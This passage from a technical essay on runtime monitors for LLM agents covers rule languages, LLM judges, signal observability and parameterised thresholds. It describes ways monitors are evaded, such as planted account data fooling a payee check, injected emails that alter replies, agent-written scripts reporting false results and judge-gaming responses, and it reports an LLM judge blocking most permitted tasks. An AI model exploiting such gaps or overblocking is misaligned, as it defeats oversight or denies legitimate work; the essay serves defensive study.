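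Temporal operators also measure time in events rather than minutes. If a rule requires an approval within the last six events, and someone stops sending routine diagnostic messages to the monitor, an old approval can fall within that window. The basic logic can't express amounts or totals, so ContrAgent handles them with counters and comparisons, which make "the refund is at most 42" a predicate. A formula that requires a confirmation "eventually" after each refund can't be violated until the session ends, when it may be too late to do much about a missing confirmation.

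### Program code

The refund rule takes a few lines of Python:

```python
def allowed(trace, call):
    if call.tool != "refund":
        return True
    return any(e.tool == "approve" and e.result == "granted"
               for e in trace)
```

One more comparison would make the function require an approval for the same order. Code can also parse a date, query a database or compare an address with a list, which temporal logic leaves to its predicates. Ferrando's example of an agent that responds to computer failures uses both forms. A temporal monitor requires an approval and a recent checkpoint before the agent repairs anything, and a Python monitor checks the destination and contents of the agent's report. For the approval, the temporal monitor needs only a yes or no, whereas the Python monitor must receive the report's actual destination.

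This freedom makes code harder to review. A reader can go through all nine cases of the automaton above, but a Python function may contain any logic. Software can test a set of formulas for contradictions before anyone uses them, but no general method does the same for arbitrary programs.

The mistakes in o1's rules were mostly in the Python functions behind tidy-looking rules. For "Avoid misplacing the lighted candle", the function did not check whether the agent was holding a lighted candle. Another function did not classify a kettle full of wine as unsafe to heat. o1 turned a vague guideline about pouring liquids into a ban on all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Its functions for protecting system files sometimes covered only the files and folders named in the examples.

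Most of these functions would pass a test based on the examples their author had seen. They fail on the next candle or folder, and a reader can't tell this from the rule's name or trigger. Formal verification of the kind VeriGuard applies to its Python functions can prove that a function meets a specification, but the proof won't catch these failures if the specification omits the same cases.

### A narrow question for a model

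In the refund example, a manager might approve the refund by email, writing "fine by me, but only for the damaged one". Pattern matching can't reliably interpret that. A compiler can leave this part to an LLM judge, which answers a question such as "Does this message approve a refund for order 4821? Answer yes, no or unclear." Software then uses the answer as the value of "approved" and checks the order of events with a formula or a function.

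Asking a model a narrow question about one message differs from giving it the whole trace and asking whether the agent followed the refund policy. A person can collect a few hundred such messages and measure how often the model answers the narrow question correctly. The cost and variability of an LLM judge remain, and a manipulated message could mislead it, so the question should at least be about a message that really came from the manager.

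In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, a language model labels each step with the predicates that are true, and progression then checks the rule against those labels. The researchers measured the labelling accuracy of six models, from the small Qwen 2.5 7B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three simulated tasks. In a science task, all six were right 98 or 99% of the time. In a cooking game, Qwen reached 87% and the others 98 or 99%. In a delivery task with trucks and packages, every model scored between 77 and 79%. Larger models did no better there, which suggests that the difficulty lay in the labelling set-up, perhaps because one action alone doesn't reveal which parts of a truck are free.

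### Compiled checks against LLM judges

The same researchers used these three tasks to compare progression with LLM judges. They gave several agents a job and a list of rules, such as delivering one package before another, and recorded what the agents did. Each judge received a complete log and the rules in English, and had to identify which rules each action broke. Some judges also received examples of compliance and violation, and others received those examples plus the correct labels for each step. The researchers ran each method 40 times and scored it by F1, which combines precision and recall.

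Progression with model-written labels scored highest throughout. Even with a small model as labeller, it matched or beat the largest models as judges. Giving the judges correct labels did not reliably help them, so their main difficulty was apparently keeping track of the order of events rather than recognising each one.

The comparison favours progression in two ways. First, the reference verdicts came from the same progression algorithm, supplied with perfect labels, so a judge that read an English rule differently from its formula lost points even if its reading was reasonable. Second, the formulas were already correct. The researchers wrote them by hand for two tasks and derived them automatically from an existing formal description for the third. The experiment therefore tests only how well each method applies an already translated rule, and leaves out the translation errors that made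 up much of the trouble in LabGuard.

A second set of tests helps explain why judges struggle. The researchers generated traces in which each step mentions a random animal, shape, colour and number, and asked models whether a whole trace satisfied a condition. Half of the traces did, so guessing would score 50%. The tests used a simple condition, which required one event to occur and another to follow at some later point, and a complex one, which had 16 alternative sequences of events.

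Smaller models began to make more mistakes when the two events in the simple condition were about ten steps apart, and their accuracy fell close to chance as the gap grew towards 1,000 steps. The strongest models stayed accurate on the simple condition but got worse on the complex one. Similarly, when the number of conditions rose from 1 to 20, smaller models got worse even on simple conditions, and the strongest models got worse on complex ones. Rewording the condition more precisely or adding the formula did not reliably help.

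A strong model could probably judge "no refund before approval" well even in a long trace, because the rule is close to the simple condition. A policy with twenty such rules would be harder to judge, particularly if they contain exceptions. The models also had to work without tools. A judge that could write and run a short search program might do much better, but it would then be compiling its own check.

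ContrAgent compares the methods on SOPBench while the agent is working. SOPBench is a set of customer-service tasks in which a written procedure permits some requests and forbids others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and was tested on 40 tasks in each of seven areas, including banking and healthcare.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
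|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second LLM judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The LLM judge blocked as many forbidden tasks as the compiled contracts, but it also prevented most of the permitted ones, which a count of forbidden tasks alone would not show. Agents under the judge completed 68% of permitted tasks when the procedure had one or two constraints, and 6% when it had ten or more.

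SOPBench supplies its procedures as structured trees of constraints, so these contracts needed much less interpretation than a policy in ordinary prose, and people reviewed them before use. Two of the preprint's three authors list an affiliation with Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent. There is also a puzzling gap between the 98% from the live test and the results on recorded runs from 23 models, where the same contracts caught about 75% of unsafe runs overall and only 54.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers attribute the misses to rules that the contracts don't cover. Perhaps the agents in the recorded runs had already avoided the more obvious violations, leaving harder ones to catch. The 98% should not be taken as the share of violations that these contracts would catch elsewhere.

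### What stays outside formal languages

Lean is a language in which mathematicians write proofs that software can check. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026, preprint) uses it to describe an agent's planned workflow. From the English instructions, a language model writes the conditions that must hold before each step and those that should hold after it. Lean then checks that each step's requirements follow from what earlier steps should have established. The proof assumes that the agent carries out each step correctly, so it can show that the plan is coherent but not that a run will succeed.

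The system evaluates the conditions in three ways to find where a real run went wrong. Lean checks conditions that have an exact definition, such as whether a variable contains data in a required format. Python programs check facts that Lean cannot, such as whether a web address responds. An LLM judge evaluates the conditions that have only an English description.

The experiments covered 50 difficult software-repair problems and 100 multiple-choice questions about AI papers. Workflows that passed Lean's check did 11.94% better on average than those that failed it. The formal conditions may not have caused the improvement, since a carefully written workflow is more likely to pass to begin with. It is also hard to tell from these tasks how much of an ordinary company policy would need an LLM judge, because software can inspect code patches and answer letters more easily than it can check whether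 an agent treats customers politely. Even an exact condition may check very little, since a refund record can have the required format but the wrong amount.

ContrAgent's other tests give some idea of what compiled checks miss. On R-Judge, a collection of 571 recorded agent runs, its contracts caught 87% of the unsafe runs, and 97% of their alarms were correct. Most of the unsafe runs they missed involved the meaning of the agent's actions, which tool names and arguments don't reveal. The contracts did much better than GPT-4o, now an old model, as a judge, but worse than AgentAuditor, an LLM judge that can look up similar past cases.

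In a test with malicious instructions hidden in emails and other tool results, 82% of the attacks that got past ContrAgent involved no harmful tool call. Some only changed what the agent told the user. A formula over tool calls cannot detect a false statement in a reply, but a narrow question about the reply might.

Compiled rules can also be too literal. For another customer-service benchmark, the researchers compiled 37 policy rules that software could check from tool names, arguments and the order of calls. One rule forbids sending text to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Between 97% and 99% of Claude 3.7's otherwise successful runs broke it. The model's score for completing a task correctly and within the rules on all four attempts was therefore zero in all three areas. Without that rule, the scores were 59%, 26% and 19%. The check applied the policy as written, but someone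 still has to decide whether such violations matter to the company.

The check for the overnight copy is probably best written as a mixture of a trigger rule, which starts the check when the agent is about to report success, and a short program, which counts the edited rows. Although the condition is about order, a temporal formula over the agent's own trace would be the wrong choice because a colleague's edit does not appear in that trace.

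## Observable monitors and the signals they read

A monitor is observable if it can read a signal for every term in its condition, from a trustworthy source and early enough for its response to help. Changing the rule language cannot fix a monitor that lacks these signals.

### Testing whether the signals are enough

Ferrando gives a formal test. Let τ and τ′ be two possible histories of a run, including events that never reach the monitor. Let obs(τ) be the part of τ that the monitor receives, and b(τ) the correct answer to the monitor's question. The signals are sufficient if, for every pair of histories that can occur,

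obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′)

If this holds, an exact monitor is possible in principle, because all histories that look the same to the monitor have the same correct answer. Otherwise, at least two histories look the same but have different correct answers, and no monitor with that view can get both right.

The copying agent's own trace fails the test because it can be identical on a quiet night and on a night when a colleague corrects an address in a finished batch, yet the assumption holds only on the quiet night. This result depends on which histories can occur. If an administrator makes the source database read-only until morning, the colleague can't make the correction and the trace is sufficient, although the monitor is then hardly needed.

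A monitor can treat every ambiguous case as unsafe, but Ferrando notes that this may also reject safe requests and doesn't recover the lost distinction. For example, a copying monitor that withheld the success report whenever an edit might have occurred would withhold it every night.

Trimming the data can also remove a distinction that a rule depends on. If a privacy filter deletes the report's destination in Ferrando's example, no later check can determine whether the report went to a permitted address. Replacing the destination with a label such as "approved recipient" would preserve enough information, if trusted software assigns the label.

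### Four ways a signal can fail

The simplest failure is that the signal a monitor needs doesn't exist. The source table may have no column for edit times, or the agent may delegate work to another company's agent. Ferrando's software can record the messages and status updates that pass between the two agents, but not what the remote agent does internally. Someone has to add logging, change the database or accept that the condition goes unchecked, because rewording the condition won't supply the missing data.

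A signal may also arrive too late for the intended response. A row's edit time, for example, is available soon enough to hold back the report of success, but not to prevent the edit. Even a check made before an action can be out of date when the action runs. Suppose two agents share a budget with 100 left. Both check the balance before either spends, and then each spends 80. Ferrando points out that an ordered log does not solve this. One solution is to make the check and the release of the action a single indivisible step.

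Other signals are proxies, which agree with the condition in ordinary cases but not in all cases. Matching row counts are a proxy for a faithful copy, and a backup file's existence is a proxy for a restorable backup. A proxy may be the best signal available, but the monitor's author should list the cases where it gives the wrong answer.

Finally, the agent itself may supply the signal. A model's claim that a manager approved a refund is an obvious case. A harder one is a genuine tool result whose content the agent determined. If the copying agent writes and runs a script that prints "0 rows changed", the trace will contain a genuine tool result with that text. An honest mistake in the script has the same effect as deliberate deception.

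Whether to trust a signal therefore depends partly on who can write to its source. The copying monitor should query the database directly, through an account that the agent can't use, and the agent should have no permission to alter edit times. A yes-or-no value for an approval is only as reliable as the software that sets it. Ferrando requires a trusted validator and a link between the approval and the right incident.

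### What a finite trace can settle

Even with good signals, a monitor must give its verdict before it has seen the rest of the run. Monitorability is the study of which conditions permit this. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) applies the same rule as Leucker and Schallhart: a monitor may give a verdict only if no continuation of the run could change it.

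"Never delete the backup" is a *safety* property, which means that every violation becomes certain at some point in the run, whatever the agent does afterward. A monitor can detect every violation, but it can't confirm that the condition holds while the agent could still delete the backup. "The agent eventually makes a backup" is the reverse, a *co-safety* property. A monitor can confirm it when the backup appears but can't refute it while the run may continue.

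A monitor that has seen only part of a run can neither confirm nor refute "Every request is eventually answered." An open request may still be answered, and even if every request so far has been answered, a later one may never be. By Aceto and colleagues' definitions, a monitor of this condition that never makes a mistake can never reach a verdict on any run, so it would be formally correct but useless.

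A deadline solves this. Suppose the condition is "every request is answered within ten minutes" and a request arrives at 14:00. If no answer has arrived by 14:10, the condition is violated, and an answer at 14:12 doesn't change that.

| Condition | Can a monitor refute it during the run? | Can a monitor confirm it during the run? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never deletes the backup | Yes | No |
| The agent eventually makes a backup | No | Yes |
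| Every request is eventually answered | No | No |
| Every request is answered within ten minutes | Yes | No |

Checking the deadline requires a separate signal from a timer. A missing answer produces no event, so a monitor that runs only on events may not run at 14:10. The deadline also changes the requirement, since the answer at 14:12 would have satisfied the original sentence.

Some conditions are only partly checkable. A monitor for "Never delete the backup, and eventually report success" can detect a deletion, but not an agent that keeps working forever without reporting success. Other conditions can become uncheckable during the run. For example, an agent might be required either to obtain approval before its first change or to keep sending status reports forever. Obtaining approval first satisfies the condition at once. But if the agent makes a change without approval, only endless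 reports could satisfy it, and no finite trace can show whether the reports will continue. Aceto and colleagues call a monitor *persistently informative* if, at every point, some continuation would lead it to a verdict. No error-free monitor of the approval-or-reports condition is persistently informative, because it can't reach a verdict after an unapproved change.

These limits matter less for tasks that end. Aceto and colleagues note that every property is monitorable if the monitor works on finite traces and can observe where they end. The overnight copy has a clear end, but an agent that answers a support inbox may run indefinitely. Some systems give provisional verdicts, such as "currently violated" while a request is open. An operator may find these useful, but they don't guarantee that the monitor will ever reach a final verdict.

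### Conditions that need two runs

Suppose a shop's agent must not let one customer's private records influence the discount it offers another. If it offers Anna 20% off, the trace of that run doesn't show whether the offer would have changed had the other customer's records been different. The condition compares two runs with the same request and different records, so one run can neither prove nor disprove a violation. Computer scientists call such conditions *hyperproperties*. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026), a preprint, gives further examples, including whether a model behaves differently when it believes it is being observed.

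A single trace may still contain statistical clues, and Xu uses a classical inequality to show how much they can help. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of traces from clean runs and P₁ that of traces from violating runs. The *total variation distance*, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ assign to the same set of traces. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of clean runs that the monitor approves and the share of violating runs that it blocks.

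Let A be the set of traces that the monitor approves. It approves a share P₀(A) of clean runs and blocks a share 1 − P₁(A) of violating runs, so

balanced accuracy = ½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)] ≤ ½ + ½TV

The last step holds because the difference in brackets can't exceed the largest such difference, which is TV. A monitor reaches the bound if it approves exactly the traces that are more likely in clean runs than in violating ones.

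For example, suppose the only difference between traces is the discount. In clean runs the agent offers 10% in 70 cases out of 100 and 20% in the other 30. In violating runs it offers each discount half the time. The TV is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so no monitor of a single trace can have a balanced accuracy above ½ + 0.2/2, or 60%. A monitor that blocks every 20% discount reaches this limit, since it approves 70% of clean runs and blocks 50% of violating ones. It would block Anna's offer, but the alarm would be weak evidence of a violation.

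The bound holds even for a perfect judge, so replacing the model that reads the trace can't raise it, but adding a signal to the trace can. If the log also showed which records the agent had opened, and the agent opened the other customer's file in every violating run but in no clean run, TV would be 1 and the bound 100%. In the overnight copy example, if the agent's trace looks the same with and without a colleague's edit, no judge can do better than 50% from that trace, but a judge that also sees edit times may do much better.

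The other approach is to obtain the second run by repeating Anna's request in a test environment, with only the other customer's records changed, and comparing the discounts. Agents often vary their answers even when the records are the same, so a single difference proves little, and the comparison may need many repetitions.

### Probing the environment before an action

Many conditions that are missing from the trace are easy to look up. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026, preprint) looks them up for coding agents, which often propose actions that assume a file, module or command exists when it doesn't. The researchers found 9,595 such mistakes in 4,398 recorded runs with 120,801 tool calls. When an agent recovered from one, it took a median of three further steps.

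StateMirror intercepts each proposed action before it runs and converts it to a standard format. It then derives the conditions that the action assumes, without using a language model, and tests each one with a read-only probe of the current environment. If a probe shows that a condition is false, StateMirror warns the agent of the specific mismatch. In one example, the agent proposes a script containing `from dvc import DVC`. StateMirror derives two conditions from this line. The first is that the agent can import the package `dvc`, and the second is that the package defines the name `DVC`. The probe finds the package but not the name, so the second condition is false.

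The predicates belong to four families:

- **Python modules and names:** whether a module is available and defines the requested name.
- **Files and directories:** whether a file to be read exists, or whether the parent directory of a new file does.
- **Commands and runtime:** whether a program is installed, a named test exists, and the software version is suitable.
- **Tools and their state:** whether the arguments fit the tool's format, and whether a file is open in the editor.

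The first two families cover over 85% of the mistakes in the recorded runs.

In a test on 2,508 actions, of which 1,401 rested on a false condition, StateMirror flagged 1,075 actions, and 1,011 of those flags were correct. Its precision was 94.0%, its recall 72.2%, and its F1 score 0.817. The median check took 1.5 milliseconds, compared with about 15 to 18 seconds for three LLM judges.

StateMirror's accuracy was 81.9%, and the best judge's was 61.6%. The preprint emphasises that the best judge reached an F1 of only 0.604, but accuracy is a better guide because the test had so many faulty actions that flagging every action would have scored an F1 of about 0.72. The judges received a condensed description of the repository and couldn't look anything up, so the gap may be due more to what they could observe than to how well they reasoned. A version of StateMirror without probes, which flagged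 every condition it derived, had a precision of only 57.9%.

Of StateMirror's 390 misses, 288 occurred before the probes ran, while it was deriving conditions from code and commands or reconstructing files. If a probe is inconclusive, StateMirror lets the condition pass and records the uncertainty. The absence of a warning therefore doesn't mean that StateMirror confirmed every condition the action depends on.

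Shan and colleagues also replayed 79 coding tasks up to the first faulty action and then let the agent continue with StateMirror blocking such actions. The agent used 15.8% less time and 11.8% fewer tokens than without blocking, but it solved 48 tasks either way. This makes sense because a missing file usually causes an error that the agent can read and act on, so StateMirror mainly saves the agent from running into that error.

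The copying agent's failure produces no error, so a similar probe could be more useful there. But StateMirror's file predicates would not detect the failure, because they test existence rather than edit times or row counts. Someone would have to add a predicate such as "no copied row has changed since the agent read it", along with a probe for it. The software would also need a trigger for the test, because the text of a success report doesn't mention edits to the source.

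### Making abstract criteria observable

A lookup can't determine whether an agent's explanation is well reasoned. If a monitor leaves such a question to an LLM judge, its criteria must still refer to something the judge can find in the text. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon preprint, tests the written criteria that such judges use. Three language models vote on whether each criterion is observable, meaning that a judge can evaluate it from the prompt, the response and any supplied context.

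One of the preprint's seven types of repair replaces abstract wording with observable wording. For example, it changes "Shows good reasoning ability" to "Identifies assumptions, derives intermediate steps, and states conclusions that follow from stated premises." A judge can look for each of these in a response, though two judges may still disagree about whether a conclusion follows.

The researchers tested the repairs by having a model write responses meant to score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose. A response counted as a successful attack if it scored at least 7 out of 10 and a separate model confirmed the violation. After repair, the success rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, and agreement between judges barely changed. These figures cover all the repairs together, so the effect of observable wording alone is unknown. The confirming model was also fallible. In a check of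 42 responses, people agreed with 72.7% of the violations it reported.

Specific wording can make attacks easier. Before repair, attacks succeeded more often against Roy and colleagues' fairly specific criteria than against a set of four broad ones, such as helpfulness and clarity, where the success rate was 33.0%. Roy and colleagues suggest that a specific criterion gives the attacker a clearer target. For instance, if a criterion requires claims to rest on evidence, an attacker can add citations that don't support the claims.

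These experiments concerned chatbot answers, but an agent's final report raises the same difficulty. "The agent was careful" could be compiled into the rule "the report lists every table that the agent checked". This is observable, but the agent writes the report and could list tables it never checked. "The trace contains a completed count query for every table" is harder to satisfy by accident or deceit, because it refers to events that other software recorded.

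### Signals for the overnight copy

The obvious signals for the copying monitor are row counts and each row's last edit time. The monitor can read both directly from the databases after the last batch, before it releases the success report.

| Signal | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Row counts in both databases | Added or deleted rows that change the total | Edited values, and a deletion offset by an addition |
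| Last-edit times of copied rows | Edits made after the agent read the row | Deleted rows, new rows, and edits that don't update the time |

The monitor uses edit times to detect the corrected address, so it depends on every program that writes to the table to update them. It would miss an address changed by a maintenance script that didn't update the edit time. Some databases also stamp a row with when the transaction began, not when the change became visible. If a colleague's transaction starts just before the agent reads the row and finishes just after, the agent copies the old address, but the edit time is earlier than the reading time. The monitor can reduce this risk by also counting edits from the minutes before each batch, though this causes some unnecessary recopying.

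Even together, the two signals can miss a change. Suppose a colleague deletes one customer and adds another after the agent has copied the table. The totals still match, and none of the remaining copied rows has a new edit time, but the new database still contains the deleted customer and lacks the added one. To detect this, the monitor has to compare the lists of customer numbers in the two databases as well as the totals.

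## Parameterised monitors and their scope, variables and thresholds

A monitor can be parameterised in two ways. Its check may include *variables* for the objects it tracks, so that an approval for order A is not mistaken for an approval for order B. Its *settings*, such as a limit of 30% or a window of 24 hours, may also be explicit values, which someone can change without rewriting the check when the table or the task changes.

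### One copy of the monitor for each object

Suppose a manager approves a refund for order A, and the agent then refunds order B. The trace is

approve(A), refund(B)

If the monitor ignores the order numbers, it receives an approval followed by a refund and accepts the trace. Roşu and Chen (2012), in *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring*, solve this by slicing the trace, grouping its events by parameter value, and running a separate copy of the ordinary monitor on each group.

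| Slice | Events in the slice | Verdict on "no refund before approval" |
|---|---|---|
| Order A | approve | Not violated |
| Order B | refund | Violated |

For the refund rule, the software can keep one automaton state per order instead of storing the slices. The first event for a new order starts a copy of the automaton in the state "waiting". Here refund(B) starts a copy for B and moves it straight to "violated". The author writes the rule as if there were only one order and declares the order number as a parameter.

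Formally, let θ be the parameter values that identify a slice, and θ′ the values that an event *e* carries. When *e* arrives after a trace τ, the slice for θ grows as follows:

slice(τ *e*, θ) = slice(τ, θ) *e* if θ contains every value in θ′, and slice(τ, θ) otherwise

An event that carries no values therefore belongs to every slice. This is correct for an event such as the end of a session, but dangerous for an approval. If the approval tool logs "granted" without an order number, the approval also enters the slice for B, and the monitor accepts the wrong refund. The framework in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) keeps every call's inputs and outputs in its trace, so rules can use the values they contain if the tools supply them.

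Some rules need two variables. One of Roşu and Chen's examples, which closely resembles the overnight copy, is the rule that a Java program must not change a collection while an iterator is stepping through it. Several iterators may be active on one collection, so each slice belongs to a pair of collection and iterator. A change event includes the collection but no iterator, so it enters the slices of all iterators on that collection. The monitor reports a violation only for the iterators that then fetch another element. Similarly, an edit to a customer table affects every copy in progress. The Java rule would miss some of these failures, though, because an edit made after the last batch still leaves the new database out of date, even though no fetch follows it.

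Roşu and Chen's slicing allows variables only at the front of a rule. Suppose the refund rule has variables for both the order and the manager. If Lee approves order B and the agent refunds it, the slice for B and Lee satisfies the rule, but the slice for B and another manager, Kim, violates it because it contains a refund and no approval. The rule was supposed to mean that *some* manager had approved, which puts the manager variable inside the rule. In this case the rule's author can drop that variable, but rules that need a variable inside require a richer language.

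The monitor also has to store every approved order so that it can check whether a later refund is allowed. Roşu and Chen point out that no better algorithm avoids this. In their tests on 15 Java programs, the faster of their two systems added 13% or less to the running time of 12 programs when it checked the iterator rule, but 251% to the worst, which produced 81 million events. An agent making a few thousand tool calls is unlikely to produce nearly that many. An agent that handles refunds for years might, and its operators may then delete old approvals to save memory. If they delete approvals after 30 days, the monitor will block a refund on day 31 even if its approval is still valid, which adds a time limit that nobody wrote into the rule.

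### What variables change in agent monitoring

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adding a variable. They replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while attackers plant instructions in the emails and files they read. The agent ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. A generic rule raised an alarm on any bank transfer without an earlier approval. The recordings contain no approvals, so the rule flagged every transfer.

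The version with a variable flagged a transfer only if the payee had never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. It raised alarms on 24% of ordinary banking runs, down from 44%, and on 70.0% of successful attacks, down from 79.2%. The additional attacks it missed sent money to a payee it already counted as known.

False alarms fell from 11 runs to 6, out of only 25 ordinary banking runs. Kekatos and colleagues also pooled 700 ordinary banking runs from many models and found that the variable removed 75 alarms and added none, which they report as highly significant. But the variable narrows the rule, so it can only remove alarms, and the size of the reduction is therefore more informative than the significance test.

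A variable is also only as trustworthy as the data that supplies its values. When the researchers planted a line that looked like account data and named the attacker's account, the monitor treated the attacker as a known payee in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. They fixed this with a second variable that ties each tool result to the lookup that requested it, so a payee counts as known only if the name came back in reply to a lookup the agent had made. After that, the planted line never worked, and the alarms on ordinary runs stayed the same. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still get past the check.

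Variables also let a rule use values that nobody knows in advance. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a new policy for each task. If the user asks the agent to refund the person who sent money last week, the policy requires the agent to list the transactions first and stores the result in a variable. The agent may then send money only if the recipient appears as a sender in the past week's transactions and the amount appears there too. Such a rule has to check that both values come from the same transaction. If it checks them separately, the agent could send Ben the 500 that Anna paid, although Ben paid only 20.

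According to the researchers' analysis, these policies rule out 93 to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo even if an attacker controls the agent completely. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, they rule out 62 to 85%, about twice as many as a simple list of permitted tools. The policies also restrict the order of calls and use LLM judges for some conditions, so these results don't show how much the variables contribute.

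### Settings and the row-drop monitor

Signal temporal logic, a language for statements about measured values over time, has a version that separates settings from the rest of the rule. *A Robust Genetic Algorithm for Learning Temporal Specifications from Data* (2017) distinguishes two kinds, time bounds and thresholds. In the template

**G**[0, *T*] (*x* ≤ *c*)

the value *x* must stay at or below *c* for the next *T* minutes. Choosing *T* = 60 and *c* = 0.3 gives a concrete formula, and changing either number leaves the template as it was. *Active Requirement Mining of Bounded-Time Temporal Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) calls such a choice a valuation. The logic can also measure how far a run was from violating the formula. If *x* peaked at 0.29, the margin was 0.01, which a plain "satisfied" would hide. LabGuard's compiler also keeps its limits in a field of their own.

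Khurana (2026), in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, a preprint, gives a full set of such values for a system in which language models write and run data-processing code. After each piece of code has run, a monitor that uses no language model compares the result with these limits:

| What the monitor checks | Warning | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions of the code | 2 | 4 |
| Rows lost | 30% | 90% |
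| Row growth | 500% | – |
| Increase in the share of empty values | 20 percentage points | – |
| Running time of one agent | 60 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Cost compared with the budget | 80% | 100% |

Khurana tuned these limits on 30 tasks from six subject areas. The 30% warning is a compromise between catching filters that silently discard data and not flagging legitimate summaries. After a 90% loss, later steps in the development tasks always gave wrong answers.

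A fixed percentage threshold can't distinguish a faulty filter from a correct summary. One of the preprint's tasks requires an average over three files with 8,760 hourly measurements each. Correctly reducing them to one number removes over 99.99% of the rows. Khurana's system also writes a contract for each step, which can specify whether the output should have the same number of rows as the input, fewer or more. Such a contract could narrow the monitor's scope. If a step should keep every row, losing even 1% is an error, so the 30% limit is far too loose. But a contract that specifies fewer rows allows both the correct average and a filter that wrongly removes 95% of the data.

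Whether a step reaches the warning limit also depends on table size, and the system first tries its code on samples of 10, 100 and 1,000 rows. A correct filter that removes each row independently with a probability of 25% will remove at least three of 10 rows, and so reach the limit, about 47% of the time. On 1,000 rows it will almost never reach the limit. A sequence of steps can also lose many rows without a warning. If three steps each remove 29% of their input, none reaches the limit, but only 0.71³, or about 36%, of the original rows remain.

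The right limit on running time depends on the model as well as the task. On one set of database questions, Khurana's system took an average of 19 seconds per task with GPT-4o and 755 seconds with GPT-5, so a limit of 60 seconds per agent can hardly be equally strict for both. He acknowledges that the monitoring limits may need adjustment for new domains. The preprint's ablation tests switch off other parts of the system, so they don't show how much these ten numbers help.

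Kekatos and colleagues found similar differences with one set of five generic rules. In banking, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but raised alarms on 79.2% of ordinary runs. In travel, the figures were 16.5% and 11.1%. Changing a single threshold would not fix this, because moving money is normal in banking tasks and rare in travel ones.

### Units, time windows, defaults and exceptions

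A threshold is easy to misread when its unit is unclear. Khurana's table puts the warning for row growth at 500%, but a case study in the same preprint gives the threshold as 5×. If growth means the increase, 500% growth makes a table six times its original size, so a table that grows from 100 rows to 550 would pass one version of the check and fail the other. Similarly, a rise of 20 percentage points in empty values takes a column from 5% to 25%, whereas a rise of 20% takes it to 6%. Including the unit in the setting's name, as in `max_size_ratio` or `max_null_increase_points`, prevents this confusion with almost no effort.

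Identical actions can pass or fail depending on a time window. One of Kekatos and colleagues' policies lets the agent export data only if the user consented within the past 24 hours. The same export passes if the consent is 12 hours old and fails if it is 48 hours old. The researchers had to write their own logs for this test because none of the three benchmarks they examined records timestamps. The test therefore shows that a monitor can apply such a window, but not how well any particular window works with real agents.

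The start of the window matters as well as its length. Another of their policies flags the third time an agent operates a device within six hours. If a programmer resets the count at fixed times, say midnight and 6:00, actions at 5:50, 5:55 and 6:05 fall into two blocks and raise no alarm. A rolling window over the previous six hours catches them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that expressing a rate over such a window requires a language with arithmetic or a special encoding.

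A monitor needs a default for any value that nobody sets. The generic rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested accept an approval from any earlier point in the run. This suits an experiment because it rules out alarms caused by too short a window, but a company may not want a year-old approval to authorise a refund today. The record should show the default so that a reviewer can object to it.

Word lists and exceptions are also settings, and they belong in the record with the other values that people can inspect and change. Kekatos and colleagues used word lists to recognise approvals, and one entry, "ack", also matched the names of Slack tools. An exception written into the code as an extra "if" is easy to forget. In the record, people can list the objects it covers, the reason for it and an expiry date. Each exception should also be as narrow as possible. If a nightly job legitimately updates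 login dates, an exception for everything the job does would also hide any addresses it changed by mistake.

### Too many settings

Each additional limit needs data, which makes it hard to solve these problems by setting a separate limit for every case. Khurana had 30 tasks for ten numbers, an average of five tasks per subject area. Many of those tasks probably involved no sudden row growth or cost overrun, so they gave little information about the corresponding limits.

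A company with 40 tables that wants different limits for weekdays, weekends and the last night of the month would need 120 limits. A month of logs contains only one month-end night, so each month-end limit would be based on a single observation. If someone ran a large correction that night, the company would treat changes of that size as normal from then on.

A design with fewer settings shares one limit across all tables and adds an exception only where someone can give a reason for it. Some values don't have to come from past runs. A privacy policy may specify a period such as 24 hours, and an engineer can measure the difference between two clocks. The remaining settings should be few enough to calibrate from the available runs.

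### The overnight copy with named parameters

The copying monitor's condition now needs a table, a time window and a limit on the share of rows changed:

changed_share(*table*) = copied rows edited within the window ÷ copied rows

The condition is violated if changed_share(*table*) > max_changed_share.

| Parameter | Kind | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `table` | Variable | One copy of the monitor runs for each customer table in the source database |
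| `margin_minutes` | Setting | Each row's window opens this many minutes before the agent reads the row and closes when the agent is about to report success |
| `max_changed_share` | Setting | The largest acceptable share, as a fraction from 0 to 1 |

If the agent has copied no rows from a table, the share is undefined and the verdict is "not applicable". Because `table` is a variable, the monitor checks each table separately, so averaging across tables can't hide heavy editing in one of them.

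The earlier version of the record counted edited rows. A share makes tables of different sizes comparable, but it can hide the failure the monitor is supposed to catch. In a table of 200,000 customers, one corrected address is a share of 0.000005. Even a limit of 0.001 would let 200 outdated rows through. For customer addresses, the limit should probably be zero.

With that limit, the record needs an exception for the login dates that the other nightly job writes. But the monitor uses the time of a row's last edit, which doesn't show which column changed. To apply the exception, the monitor needs a change log that names the columns, or it must compare the columns other than the login date for each edited row in the two databases.

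## Actionable monitors and the response to an alarm

A monitor is actionable if each verdict leads to a stated response by a named party, soon enough to help. The time available depends on the action.

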